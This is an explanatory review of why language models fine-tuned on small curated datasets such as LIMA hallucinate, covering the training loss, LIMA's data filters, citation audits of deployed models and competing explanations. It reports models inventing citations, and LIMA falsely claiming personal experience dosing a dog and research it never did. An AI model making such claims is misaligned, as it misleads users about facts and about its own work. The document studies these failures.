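# Hallucination after fine-tuning on small curated datasets: invented citations and niche facts in LIMA-style models

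## LIMA and fine-tuning on small curated datasets

A language model that answers questions has usually been trained in at least two stages, first on large amounts of text and then on example answers that teach it to behave like an assistant. The set of examples can be small. In 2023, a thousand were enough for LIMA, whose answers people sometimes preferred to those of the leading commercial systems. Models of this kind also hallucinate, meaning that they present false or unsupported statements as fact, sometimes including the author and year of a book that doesn't exist. Researchers disagree about how much the example answers cause this, and how.

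### Pretraining, base models and supervised fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It generates text by repeatedly picking a next token and appending it to the sequence. Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of raw text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions.

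Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference between a base model and an assistant with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both models correctly name George W. Bush. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further as an assistant, gives the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

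Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first step from the one kind of model to the other. The trainer pairs prompts with finished answers, and the model learns to reproduce each answer token by token. If *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ to *y*_T are the tokens of the answer and θ stands for the weights, the quantity that training lowers is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

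The loss is the sum, over the tokens in the answer, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each actual next token. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, while one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. Prompt tokens usually add nothing because trainers mask them out, as *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes. Some recipes, including the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), also divide the sum by the length of the answer so that long answers don't dominate.

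The formula has no term for whether an answer is true or whether the base model had already learned the facts in it. Suppose a training answer mentions that a village bridge opened in 1874. The sum treats the tokens of the date the same way as those of the courteous opening sentence. If the base model had not learned the date, those tokens have a high loss, and training raises their probability. Researchers disagree about what else the model learns from this.

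### The LIMA data and training run

In *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"), Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a Meta base model with 65 billion weights, on exactly 1,000 prompt-answer pairs, or about 750,000 tokens. They did not use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method by which most commercial assistants of the time had learned from human ratings. Alignment here means fitting a model's answers to what users want.

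| Source | Examples | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts (fiction) | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions (language tasks) | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the paper's own authors | 200 | 334 |

By these averages, wikiHow supplies a fifth of the examples and a little over half of the answer text.

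The selection rules relied on community votes and style. From Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, Zhou and colleagues took high-scoring questions and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. They removed answers under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, answers in the first person and answers that referred to other answers. They also stripped links from the remaining answers, so an answer that relied on a linked page kept its claim without the link to its source. In one case they did consider reliability, using the popular forum r/AskReddit only for test prompts because its top answers "are not necessarily reliable". They describe no step that compared the training answers with what LLaMA 65B had already learned.

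Some of those answers are very detailed. One, on whether the Millennium Falcon of *Star Wars* was a mass-produced ship, gives its serial number. Another, which the authors wrote themselves, traces the unclaimed territory of Bir Tawil to borders that officials drew in 1899 and 1902. At least one answer in the set contains a citation. An *unfamiliar claim* is a claim in a training answer, true or false, that the base model has not reliably learned. Finding out whether the serial number is an unfamiliar claim would require querying the base model.

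Zhou and colleagues wrote 13 training prompts with some toxic or malicious content and answered them with partial or full refusals, but they describe no training example of *abstention*, which is declining to answer because the model does not know.

Training ran for 15 epochs, or passes over the data, in batches of 32 examples, with a learning rate that fell from 0.00001 to 0.000001. The team chose by hand among versions saved from the 5th to the 10th epoch, looking at answers to 50 held-out prompts, so the chosen model had seen each training answer, details included, at least five times. They chose by hand because perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text outside its training set, rose during training even as ChatGPT's grades of the answers improved. Rising perplexity is normally a sign that a model is memorising its examples.

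### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues designed the experiment to test what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Internet text includes arguments, advertisements and explanations, for example, and alignment would teach the model to write explanations. If this is right, they argue, a rather small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

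Two side experiments fit the corollary well. Adding 30 multi-turn dialogues to the data raised the share of excellent replies in live conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%. Adding six examples with formatting demands improved the model's handling of structured requests, and it could then lay out a marketing plan although the data contained none. (One may wonder, then, how few answers with references in them it would take to teach a model to supply references.)

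But success with a small dataset is limited evidence for the hypothesis that fine-tuning teaches only format. The result would look the same if fine-tuning also taught some stray facts and a few bad habits that the judges did not notice.

The hypothesis has a further difficulty, which Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, press: "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" have no precise meaning in it, so supporters and critics have argued past each other. They propose a measurable substitute. Let the complexity of a task *T* at performance δ, given a model's weights θ, be the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance with the model's help:

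$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The hypothesis is then that many tasks which would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the minimum length exactly, but any working program gives an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues find that programs of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image file, can adapt a model to perform strongly on some of their tasks. This is good evidence that adaptation can require little new information, but it doesn't show what fine-tuning on a thousand long answers adds to a model beyond that minimum.

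Others reject the hypothesis more firmly. Lambert grants that a few thousand samples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on a narrow set of evaluations, but he points out that these gains often fail to carry over to harder capabilities. He also notes that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise a base model's scores across a suite of reasoning tests. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the superficial part of what alignment adds, gives only that part to a base model, and finds that the result still trails the fully aligned model on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. If this is right, full alignment improves truthfulness more than style alone does.

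### What the evaluations measured

Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA on 300 prompts, 230 written by a second group of the authors and 70 from r/AskReddit. For each prompt, crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with another model's and marked which they preferred, or that neither was significantly better. They preferred LIMA's answer or judged the two equal in 43% of cases against GPT-4 (GPT-4's answer was preferred in the other 57%), 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. The comparisons used the April 2023 versions of these four models. LIMA also did better than LLaMA 65B fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset.

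The team asked annotators to imagine they had written the prompt and to say which answer was better. The instructions did not include checking facts. In a separate exercise, the team graded 50 answers by hand, again on how well they met the prompt's requirements, and rated 25 as excellent, 19 as meeting the requirements and 6 as failing.

The appendices contain no fact-checking step either. They cover sample training data, the perplexity finding, the annotation screen, the grading prompt for ChatGPT and the formatting experiment. The claim that "less is more" rests partly on the grading prompt. In tests with a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, training on up to sixteen times as much data did not improve the grade, while filtering the data for quality raised it by half a point on a six-point scale. The scale measures helpfulness. Its upper grades require clear, complete and detailed answers,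 and the highest also requires visible structure such as headings or bullet points. None of the six grade descriptions mentions accuracy. Later experiments have found that judges reward style.

Zhou and colleagues print a sample dialogue in which LIMA's fluent text contains a factual error. LIMA initially identifies Neil Armstrong as the first person to step on the Moon. A few turns later, in an imagined eyewitness account, it describes Buzz Aldrin stepping out first and Armstrong following. Zhou and colleagues do not comment on the error.

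The closest thing to an early check on knowledge was *LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned two other base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA's data. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred these models to versions trained on more than 50,000 examples, but they scored lower than those versions on conventional benchmarks such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Training on a random thousand examples from one of the larger sets matched training on the full set on the benchmarks, which suggests that much of the gap arose because LIMA's long, open-ended answers are poor practice for short quiz questions. The lower scores are therefore weak evidence that LIMA's data damaged what the models knew.

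### Terms for knowledge and error

Testing whether fine-tuning makes a model less truthful requires knowing what the model could state beforehand. *Parametric knowledge* is what a model can state from its weights alone, without documents or search, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

Long answers need a smaller unit than the answer, since most mix true and false. An *atomic claim* is a single checkable statement taken from a longer text. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three: the city, the year and the prizes. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, built a measure on this unit. For an answer *y* with a list of atomic claims *A_y* and a reference source *C*,

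$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

and a model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the prompts that it answers. Had the sentence put Curie's birth in Kraków, its score would be two thirds. Min and colleagues asked models for short biographies and checked them against Wikipedia. ChatGPT, in its 2023 version, scored 58.3%, and its score fell from about 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure.

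When fine-tuned models are compared, a model that states less can score higher because the measure covers only precision. A model that declines the hard prompts can also score higher because the measure leaves abstentions out of the average. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, uses the same two steps of extracting claims and then checking them.

*Guessing*, one of two ways a false claim can arise, is hallucination about something the base model never learned. For example, the base model could not date a village bridge, and the fine-tuned model gives 1874 or 1912 with equal confidence. A *fabricated citation*, a reference to a work that does not exist, is often a guess. Citing a real work with the wrong year or author is a different error.

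*Factual forgetting* is hallucination about something the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) use "hallucination" only for this case, not for errors that stem from gaps in pretraining. In their example, a model learns in fine-tuning that an invented city, Bergadena, is in Greece, and then makes errors about real cities such as Milan. The two kinds of error look alike, and only a test of the model before fine-tuning can distinguish them. LIMA's evaluation did not include such a test.

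### Small curated sets since 2023

LIMA fine-tuned a base model from early 2023 and compared it with the assistants available that spring. Later papers applied the idea to other kinds of work. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 26.7% to 50%. The team's grader judged only 53.6% of the training solutions correct, but they deliberately kept the incorrect ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used 78 demonstrations of software and research work. These averaged 42,400 tokens each, for a total of about 3.3 million, over four times the text in LIMA.

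In 2026 a small dataset often serves as a "cold start", a brief round of SFT that teaches the format of a task before reinforcement learning. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) uses 4,791 demonstrations from the game Minecraft for this, and *HaPRL* (2026) uses about 6,000 for a model that searches images. Like LIMA, *HaPRL* selected checkpoints by the quality of sample outputs, because checkpoints with lower loss frequently fell into repetitive loops. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), going from 5,000 to 15,000 fresh examples lowered the loss by about 20% on one dataset and 8% on another, but lower loss may not mean better answers.

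*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* now teaches "the LIMA principle" as standard practice. Among other things, the principle requires every training response to be factually accurate. But an accurate response can still contain facts that are new to the model, such as the serial number of the Millennium Falcon.

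## Observed cases in LIMA and in other models

One of LIMA's training answers explains that glial cells, the supporting cells of the brain, can migrate, and cites "(Klämbt, 2009)". In *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) use this answer to illustrate how carefully written training data could make a model less truthful. They call the reference "likely too niche" for the model to have learned in pretraining, and suggest that training on such details may encourage confident but inaccurate answers to other questions.

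### The glial cell answer

The answer appears to come from Biology Stack Exchange, where the user AliceD replied in December 2014 to the question "Can brain cells move?" The reply cites seven sources in brackets, including "(Tsai and Miller, 2002)" and "(Imitola et al., 2004)", but has no reference list. For six of the seven, the text gives only surnames and a year.

Klämbt's work exists and appears to be the review article *Modes and regulation of glial migration in vertebrates and invertebrates*, which describes a pronounced ability to migrate as a hallmark of all glial cells. So the reference is sensible, and the training answer does not teach the model a falsehood here.

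The sentence contains two atomic claims, that glial cells migrate and that a 2009 work by Klämbt supports this. LLaMA 65B had probably learned the first, which is ordinary neuroscience. The second is far more obscure, so Wu and colleagues infer that the model had not learned it. They may be wrong about this paper, because it is a review article and scientists tend to cite those more than ordinary papers. Some of the other six sources may be better examples. Someone could check by giving the base model the sentence up to the opening bracket and measuring the probability it assigns to "Klämbt, 2009".

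Training raises that probability, but the model could do this either by memorising one pairing of a topic with a name or by learning to follow biological claims with a surname and a year. Only the second would lead it to invent references in answers about other subjects.

### What LIMA's filters removed

AliceD's readers could check the sources. In a comment in *Timeline for Can brain cells move?* (2014), the log of edits and comments on the answer, AliceD tells a doubtful reader to "follow the citing link", so the bracketed names were probably hyperlinks. If so, the model got only the names, because LIMA removed links.

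Zhou and colleagues also removed links and some sections of text from the wikiHow articles. One article, on how to be a lazy college student, reports that "experts" think students now work far fewer hours than in 1961, but the printed excerpt does not name the experts. Such an answer shows the model how to attribute a claim without giving a source that anyone could look up. A model trained on many such answers could plausibly learn to mention evidence without having any, but this is an inference that Zhou and colleagues did not test.

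The rule against first-person answers may also matter. People often express doubt in the first person ("I think", "I'm not sure", "if I remember correctly"), so the remaining answers probably contained fewer admissions of uncertainty than the forum as a whole. This too is an inference. People also use the first person to express confidence ("I have done this for years"), and nobody seems to have counted which use is more common among the discarded answers. Doubt in the third person also survived the filter. The answer about the Millennium Falcon includes the phrase "it's not clear" about how much of the ship is standard equipment, and a mathematics answer cites Wikipedia for its definition.

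AliceD's answer passes the first-person rule, although AliceD writes that the conclusion comes "after sifting through various publications", which only a person could have done. A model that learns to reproduce this sentence learns to report a literature search it never did.

The sampling method may have increased the share of specialist material further. Zhou and colleagues discarded five niche Stack Exchange communities, but they then sampled from the remaining 174 with a "temperature" of τ = 3 to spread the examples more evenly. In the usual form of this method, a community with *n*ᵢ questions has a probability of selection of

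$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j n_j^{1/\tau}}$$

With τ = 3, a community a thousand times the size of another is only ten times as likely to supply an example. This is a reasonable way to get variety, but it gives small communities, where questions are often more specialised, much more weight than sampling in proportion to size would.

An experiment could separate these effects by training one model on answers with the links and first-person sentences left in and another on the filtered versions. Zhou and colleagues applied all the filters together when they tested filtering, so their test cannot separate the effects.

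### Answers that LIMA printed and what they show

Three outputs in Zhou and colleagues' paper are relevant to the question, but none refers to a book or article.

A user asks LIMA to order a large pizza from Domino's. LIMA replies that it has a link to the company's website, but gives "[Link]" instead of an address. The researchers may have inserted this placeholder in place of a real or invented address. The caption explains that a grey "[...]" marks text they trimmed, but it does not explain "[Link]". The model could also have written the placeholder itself. At least one of its training answers, an email invitation to a book club, contains bracketed placeholders such as "[Friend's Name]" and "[Date & Time]", and the preprocessing had removed links from most of the longer answers. Either way, "[Link]" is not clear evidence of an invented source. The end of the reply is more misleading, because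 LIMA says it cannot place the order because it lacks the user's credit card details and address, when it has no means of placing orders at all.

Another user wants to put something in the food of a neighbour's dog to stop it barking. LIMA answers, "I have used Benadryl (diphenhydramine) to quiet dogs before," and then describes side effects, tablet sizes and liquid concentrations. Zhou and colleagues present this answer as a safety failure but do not mention that the claim of experience is false. They report that LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts and did worse when the harmful intention was only implied.

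The Benadryl answer is a hallucination, but LIMA's training data may not have caused it. The first-person rule should have kept answers like this out of the Stack Exchange examples, and wikiHow articles rarely mention the writer's own pets. The short stories and poems may have taught the model some first-person narration. A more likely source is the large amount of forum text in pretraining, where people describe what they have given their dogs. If so, fine-tuning failed to suppress a tendency the base model already had. The model answered as if it were a person, which is not quite the same as guessing or factual forgetting, since no fact about dogs was missing or lost.

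The closest thing to an invented source is in a marketing plan for a coffee shop. The user gives no name or location, but LIMA calls the shop Java Jolt, places it in Pittsburgh and writes that "market research indicates" a significant opportunity there. It adds that the plan is based on extensive research into local conditions, although there was no research. Business plans contain such sentences by convention, however, and the user may have read the plan as a template to fill in. The version trained with extra formatting examples makes no such claim in the part of its plan that Zhou and colleagues print, although none of the added examples they describe was about honesty.

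The researchers chose these few answers for other purposes, so they don't show how often LIMA invents things. There appears to be no published count of fabricated citations from a model trained on LIMA alone. Wu and colleagues' experiments, which remove unfamiliar claims from training answers, score the accuracy of biographies and descriptions, and the published outputs from LLaMA-2 models trained on LIMA's data are only examples. The link between citations in training answers and invented citations in a model's output is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. Researchers could test it fairly easily by training one model on LIMA as it stands and another on LIMA with the citations deleted, asking both several hundred questions that do not mention sources, and looking up every reference they give.

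### Fabricated and corrupted references

Researchers have counted invented references in other models, mostly commercial assistants. Their totals depend heavily on what they count as invented. A *corrupted reference*, unlike a fabricated citation, points to a real work but gets some of its details wrong. If a model wrote "(Klämbt, 2008)" in an answer about glial migration, it would probably have learned something about the real review rather than attached a surname at random.

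A surname and year alone are often not enough to tell which of these has happened, since many people called Müller published something in 2008. Audits, which are systematic checks of many references, avoid this problem by having models give full titles, authors and journals. But this task differs from the one in LIMA's training answer, where AliceD offered sources for a question whose title did not ask for any.

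### An audit of ten deployed models

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models from seven developers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. The models had no search access. In the main condition, Naser asked for at least eight papers and told the models to cite only those they were confident existed. Half of these prompts were for seminal work and half for recent advances, and each model answered every prompt three times. In another condition, models chose five papers from a supplied list.

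Naser extracted 69,557 citations and searched for each in three databases of scholarly literature. The score for a match was, on a scale from 0 to 100,

$$S = 100\,(0.6\,T + 0.2\,A + 0.2\,Y)$$

where *T* is the similarity of the titles, *A* the overlap between the lists of authors and *Y* the agreement of the years. Naser counted a citation as real if it scored at least 80 and as hallucinated otherwise. By this measure GPT-5-mini hallucinated 11.4% of its citations, the lowest rate, and Claude Haiku 4.5 hallucinated 56.8%, the highest.

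These rates mix works that don't exist with works that the model described badly. Naser's breakdown of the unconfirmed citations, converted here into shares of all citations, makes the mixture visible:

| Best score | Naser's description | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | Confirmed real | 58.3% |
| 65–79 | Probably real | 24.3% |
| 50–64 | Near miss, a corrupted version of a real title | 12.9% |
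| 30–49 | Loosely inspired by a real work | 2.0% |
| Below 30 | Outright fabrication | 2.5% |

More than half of the citations counted as hallucinated are therefore probably real. A model with web search also looked up 75 citations from the 65–79 band and judged 71 genuine. If the whole band is counted as real, the share of hallucinated citations falls to between 9.3% and 23.8% across the ten models.

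Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references and seldom invent them. This is plausible for the 65–79 band, but lower scores are harder to interpret. Titles in a narrow field share most of their words, so an invented paper on the seismic design of steel frames will resemble several real ones. A score of 55 could therefore come from either a distorted reference or an invented one. The formula can also miss distortion, because a citation with the right title and year but entirely wrong authors scores 60 + 20 = 80, which is enough to count as confirmed.

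Another problem with the published overall rates for each model is that they are probably too low for citations from memory, on Naser's strict definition. Models hallucinated 55.0% of citations when the prompt asked for seminal papers and 74.1% when it asked for recent ones, but only 41.7% of all citations. The total must therefore include other responses, presumably those in which models chose from a supplied list, which is an easier task.

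Each model received the same prompt three times. References that a model gave only once matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave at least twice. This is consistent with models repeating references they have learned and otherwise making up a new one each time. Hallucination was least common in artificial intelligence (26.6%) and most common in structural engineering (50.1%). Structural engineering publishes more of its work in subscription journals, so the models probably had less of its text to learn from.

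### The unprompted control

Naser also ran a control in which the models explained the same topics without being asked for references. None of the 3,030 responses contained a citation that the software recognised. Naser infers that requests for citations, rather than an intrinsic tendency of the models, cause the hallucination.

The control doesn't support this. Its instructions included "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references", and the user's prompt repeated the point. The result shows that all ten models can obey an instruction not to cite, but the control didn't test what they do when a user simply asks whether brain cells can move.

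The software also applied a stricter test in this condition. It counted a citation only if the text had at least two of three features: a name and year, the name of a journal or conference, and either a digital identifier or a volume and page number. "(Klämbt, 2009)" has only the first. The software would therefore have counted no citations from a model that had learned to cite exactly as AliceD does, even if its answers were full of invented references.

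### An audit of biomedical references

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, separated fabrication from corruption more carefully. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked models to supply it in full, with a PubMed identifier or a DOI (codes that each identify one publication). The 26 models, released by eight developers between March 2023 and May 2026, could not search the web. The team looked up every title in four indexes and reviewed possible matches by hand.

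Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a fabricated citation, meaning the title matched no indexed paper. Another 30.9% were "verifiable", with a real title and an identifier that led to the same paper, and 12.0% had a real title but no working identifier. The models declined to answer in the remaining 1.7%. Any real paper counted as a match, even if it was not the one the team had removed or it did not support the passage.

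Many of the verifiable references still contained errors. The journal was correct in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the list of authors was correct in only 51.7%. Typically the model gave the right first author and invented the rest. Of all responses, 14.9% were correct in every field. About 28% therefore named a real paper but got some detail wrong or lacked a usable identifier, roughly half the share that were fabricated outright. In one case a model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics.

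The invented coauthors illustrate how a single reference can combine familiar and unfamiliar details. A citation such as "Smith et al." repeats only the first author's name, so the other names may appear in far fewer places. The model would then have learned only part of the author list and would invent names to complete it in the expected format. Topaz and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it fits the pattern they found.

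The team also checked whether models were repeating existing fake references. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference the team removed from the published paper was itself a fake. The models rarely reproduced these fakes and mostly made up new references. The titles they generated had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the original fakes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers almost never matched.

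Fabrication rates varied widely between models. Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral, fabricated 98.4% of its references. Claude Opus 4.8 had a fabrication rate of 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the prompts, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of fully correct responses, at 54.6%. The five models first released in 2026 had a combined fabrication rate of 35.3%.

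The two audits got very different results for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Naser's software confirmed about half of its citations, while Topaz and colleagues could verify only 2.2%. A model that can list some well-known papers on a topic may be unable to find one for a particular sentence, and Topaz and colleagues also required a working identifier. A model's fabrication rate therefore depends on the task and may not hold in ordinary conversation.

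Models with web search still produce corrupted references. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three such models the title and at least one author of each of 931 real papers and asked for complete entries in BibTeX, a bibliography format. The models filled in 83.6% of the fields correctly, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Some errors affected a single field. In other entries the author, title and venue were all wrong, as if the model had substituted a different work. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the gap to the models' reliance on parametric knowledge (what they learned in training), although a check on the artificial intelligence papers in the sample suggests that search engines also had not yet indexed the newest work.

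### Why the audits cannot isolate fine-tuning

None of these audits shows that SFT caused the fabrications, because the researchers tested only finished models and did not compare the same model before and after SFT. The models' developers do not publish the full training data. Post-training (everything after pretraining) is also much larger for these models than for LIMA, and it usually includes reinforcement learning on human preferences or other rewards. Any stage of post-training could raise or lower the number of invented references.

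Comparing models from one developer doesn't solve the problem. Naser found that the hallucination rate fell from 45.3% in GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% in GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% in Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% in Haiku 4.5. Naser suggests that Haiku's safety training may have had an unintended effect, that its pretraining data may have contained fewer bibliographic records, or that Anthropic may not have tested for citations, but acknowledges that the data are not enough to choose between these explanations. Topaz and colleagues also note that newer models may do better partly because their training data extend later, and that the study's comparisons do not isolate the effect of training.

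Some of the differences probably come from post-training. Claude Opus 4.8 declined over half the prompts on the grounds that it could not supply reliable details, and a base model is unlikely to do this so consistently without further training. But here post-training would have reduced fabrication, whereas Wu and colleagues fear that LIMA's answers increase it. The audits are compatible with both effects.

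The audits also cannot distinguish guessing from factual forgetting without a test before fine-tuning. A model that invents the coauthors of a real paper may never have learned their names, or it may have been able to list them before fine-tuning.

A better design is to follow one model through its training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) sets out such a comparison, using versions of the same models saved after pretraining, SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. Some questions have well-indexed sources that a competent model should be able to cite, while others have no correct source, so any citation given for those must be fabricated. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis before querying any model. This design can show at which stage fabrication rises or falls, but it cannot separate the effects of different SFT examples. Testing whether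 answers like AliceD's are responsible requires changing those answers and keeping the rest of the training the same.

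## The competing explanations and what each predicts

Five explanations for these hallucinations recur in the literature: imitation beyond knowledge, style imitation, missing abstentions, factual forgetting and inheritance from pretraining. How a researcher changes the training answers depends on what they think is wrong with them. A researcher who blames unfamiliar claims will delete those claims, one who blames long and detailed answers will shorten them, and one who blames the lack of any "I don't know" will add answers that say it. The explanations overlap, so a single result often fits several of them.

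### Imitation beyond knowledge

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known explanation in a 2023 talk on truthfulness. According to The Decoder, he described the base model as a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from the graph and produces answers. Suppose a training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars*. The graph already contains the answer, science fiction, so the model learns to look up a fact and report it. But if another example asks for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and the graph doesn't contain it, the model learns to produce a title without having one to look up, even though the training answer, *Solo*, is correct.

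In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) expanded the talk into a longer argument. It applies only to requests that depend on what the model itself knows, not to those that supply a text to work from or ask for fiction. When a training answer goes beyond the model's knowledge, the model may memorise that one question and answer, which does little harm or good. Or it may generalise and learn to make things up. Trainers can't keep such answers out because nobody has a list of what the base model knows.

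Schulman and Goldberg both extended this reasoning to the small models that many developers were training on ChatGPT's answers in 2023. ChatGPT knew facts that the small models did not, so Schulman expected those models to hallucinate more. Goldberg added that they might also learn to decline questions they could have answered, if ChatGPT had declined them. The same reasoning applies to training on answers written by human experts. AliceD could consult publications, but LLaMA 65B had to reproduce the result from memory.

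One reader of Goldberg's note objected that the graph stays fixed only if fine-tuning changes just the last few layers of the model. If it changes all the weights, the reader argued, the model can learn that the film is called *Solo*, as it would in pretraining. This is a fair criticism of Schulman's account, but learning one title doesn't help the model with the next film it has never heard of.

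Another reader pointed to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote. One of its charts shows less hallucination after SFT than in the base model or after reinforcement learning. A third reader replied that SFT did better than reinforcement learning only in the largest model. A better reply is that the chart measures invented details in tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contains the facts, and Goldberg's argument doesn't cover those tasks.

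Goldberg says that the argument "provably holds", but the note contains neither a proof nor an experiment. Goldberg argues convincingly that the loss pushes a model to state things it can't recall. But the claim that this push becomes a general habit, strong enough to affect questions on other subjects, is empirical and has to be tested. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) makes the same claim about single facts within long answers and tests it.

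Two fine-tuning sets could test whether unfamiliar facts teach a model to guess. Their answers would have the same length, layout and number of details, but the base model would know the details in only one set. If models trained on the two sets guessed equally often about new subjects, the unfamiliar facts could not be the cause.

### An illustration with citations in 5% of answers

A made-up dataset shows what the loss can and can't teach. It has 1,000 training answers, of which 50 contain one author-year citation in the style of "(Klämbt, 2009)", each to a different work. Let *q* be the probability, according to the model, that an answer includes a citation. Treating this as a single choice, its contribution to the SFT loss is

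$$-50\ln q \;-\; 950\ln(1-q)$$

which is smallest at *q* = 50/1,000 = 5%. If the base model would have cited in one answer out of a thousand, this part of the loss starts at about 346 and can fall to about 199. All 1,000 answers bear on *q*, including those without a citation, so the model gets plenty of evidence about how often to cite. It also gets 50 consistent examples of the form, with a bracket, a surname, a comma and a year.

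Each reference, however, appears in only one answer. The model can lower its loss by memorising all 50, but none of them is likely to be right for a new question about, say, the history of canals. The model will still open a bracket for a citation after a statement about canals about one time in twenty, and once it has, it will rarely abandon the citation. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, remark in a footnote that a continuation such as "actually never mind, I have no idea" is unlikely, because the training text does not contain such retractions. If the model has not learned a suitable reference, its probabilities spread over surnames and years that would suit the subject, and it samples from those.

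How many of these citations are guesses depends on which training answers contain citations. Suppose the base model knows a suitable reference for 200 of the 1,000 training prompts. If the 50 citations are spread evenly, 10 are in answers to those prompts and 40 are in answers to the other 800, a rate of 5% in both groups. On 1,000 similar new prompts, a model that copies these rates will write about 40 references it doesn't know. Now suppose an editor changes the data so that all 50 citations are in answers to the 200 familiar prompts and name works the model knows. The rate is then 25% for the familiar prompts and zero for the others, but still 5% overall. A model with some internal signal of what it knows could then learn to cite only when it knows a suitable reference.

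### Style imitation

The rearranged dataset distinguishes imitation beyond knowledge from style imitation. Under style imitation, the model copies the answers' length, density of detail and use of citations, regardless of what it knows. With either version of the data, it would cite in 5% of answers and guess about 40 references per thousand answers.

Few researchers argue that style imitation alone explains these hallucinations. Becker and colleagues come close when they observe that SFT teaches a model when to answer, how much detail to give and how confident to sound, but they treat this as working together with unfamiliar claims. The superficial alignment hypothesis also leads naturally to style imitation, since a format that requires references requires them on every subject.

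Longer answers could be much more likely to contain an error even if fine-tuning left the model's knowledge unchanged. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with five claims is then entirely correct 59% of the time, and an answer with thirty claims only 4% of the time, though the average FActScore is 90% in both cases. Later claims in a long answer are probably less reliable, since the model has already used the well-known facts. A model that imitates the length of LIMA's wikiHow answers would face both problems.

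If style is the cause, training on shorter answers without citations should produce a model that makes fewer false statements per answer, even if the remaining claims are as unfamiliar to the model as before. This explanation would be less likely if that change made no difference, or if replacing unfamiliar details with familiar ones helped without a change in style.

### Missing abstentions

Schulman also argued that fine-tuning data should include answers that express uncertainty, question a false premise or admit a mistake. LIMA describes no abstentions in its data. A model trained on a thousand questions, each followed by an attempt to answer it, may not learn to decline. On this view, the model hallucinates because the data lacks abstentions, and the unfamiliar facts in the answers may be harmless.

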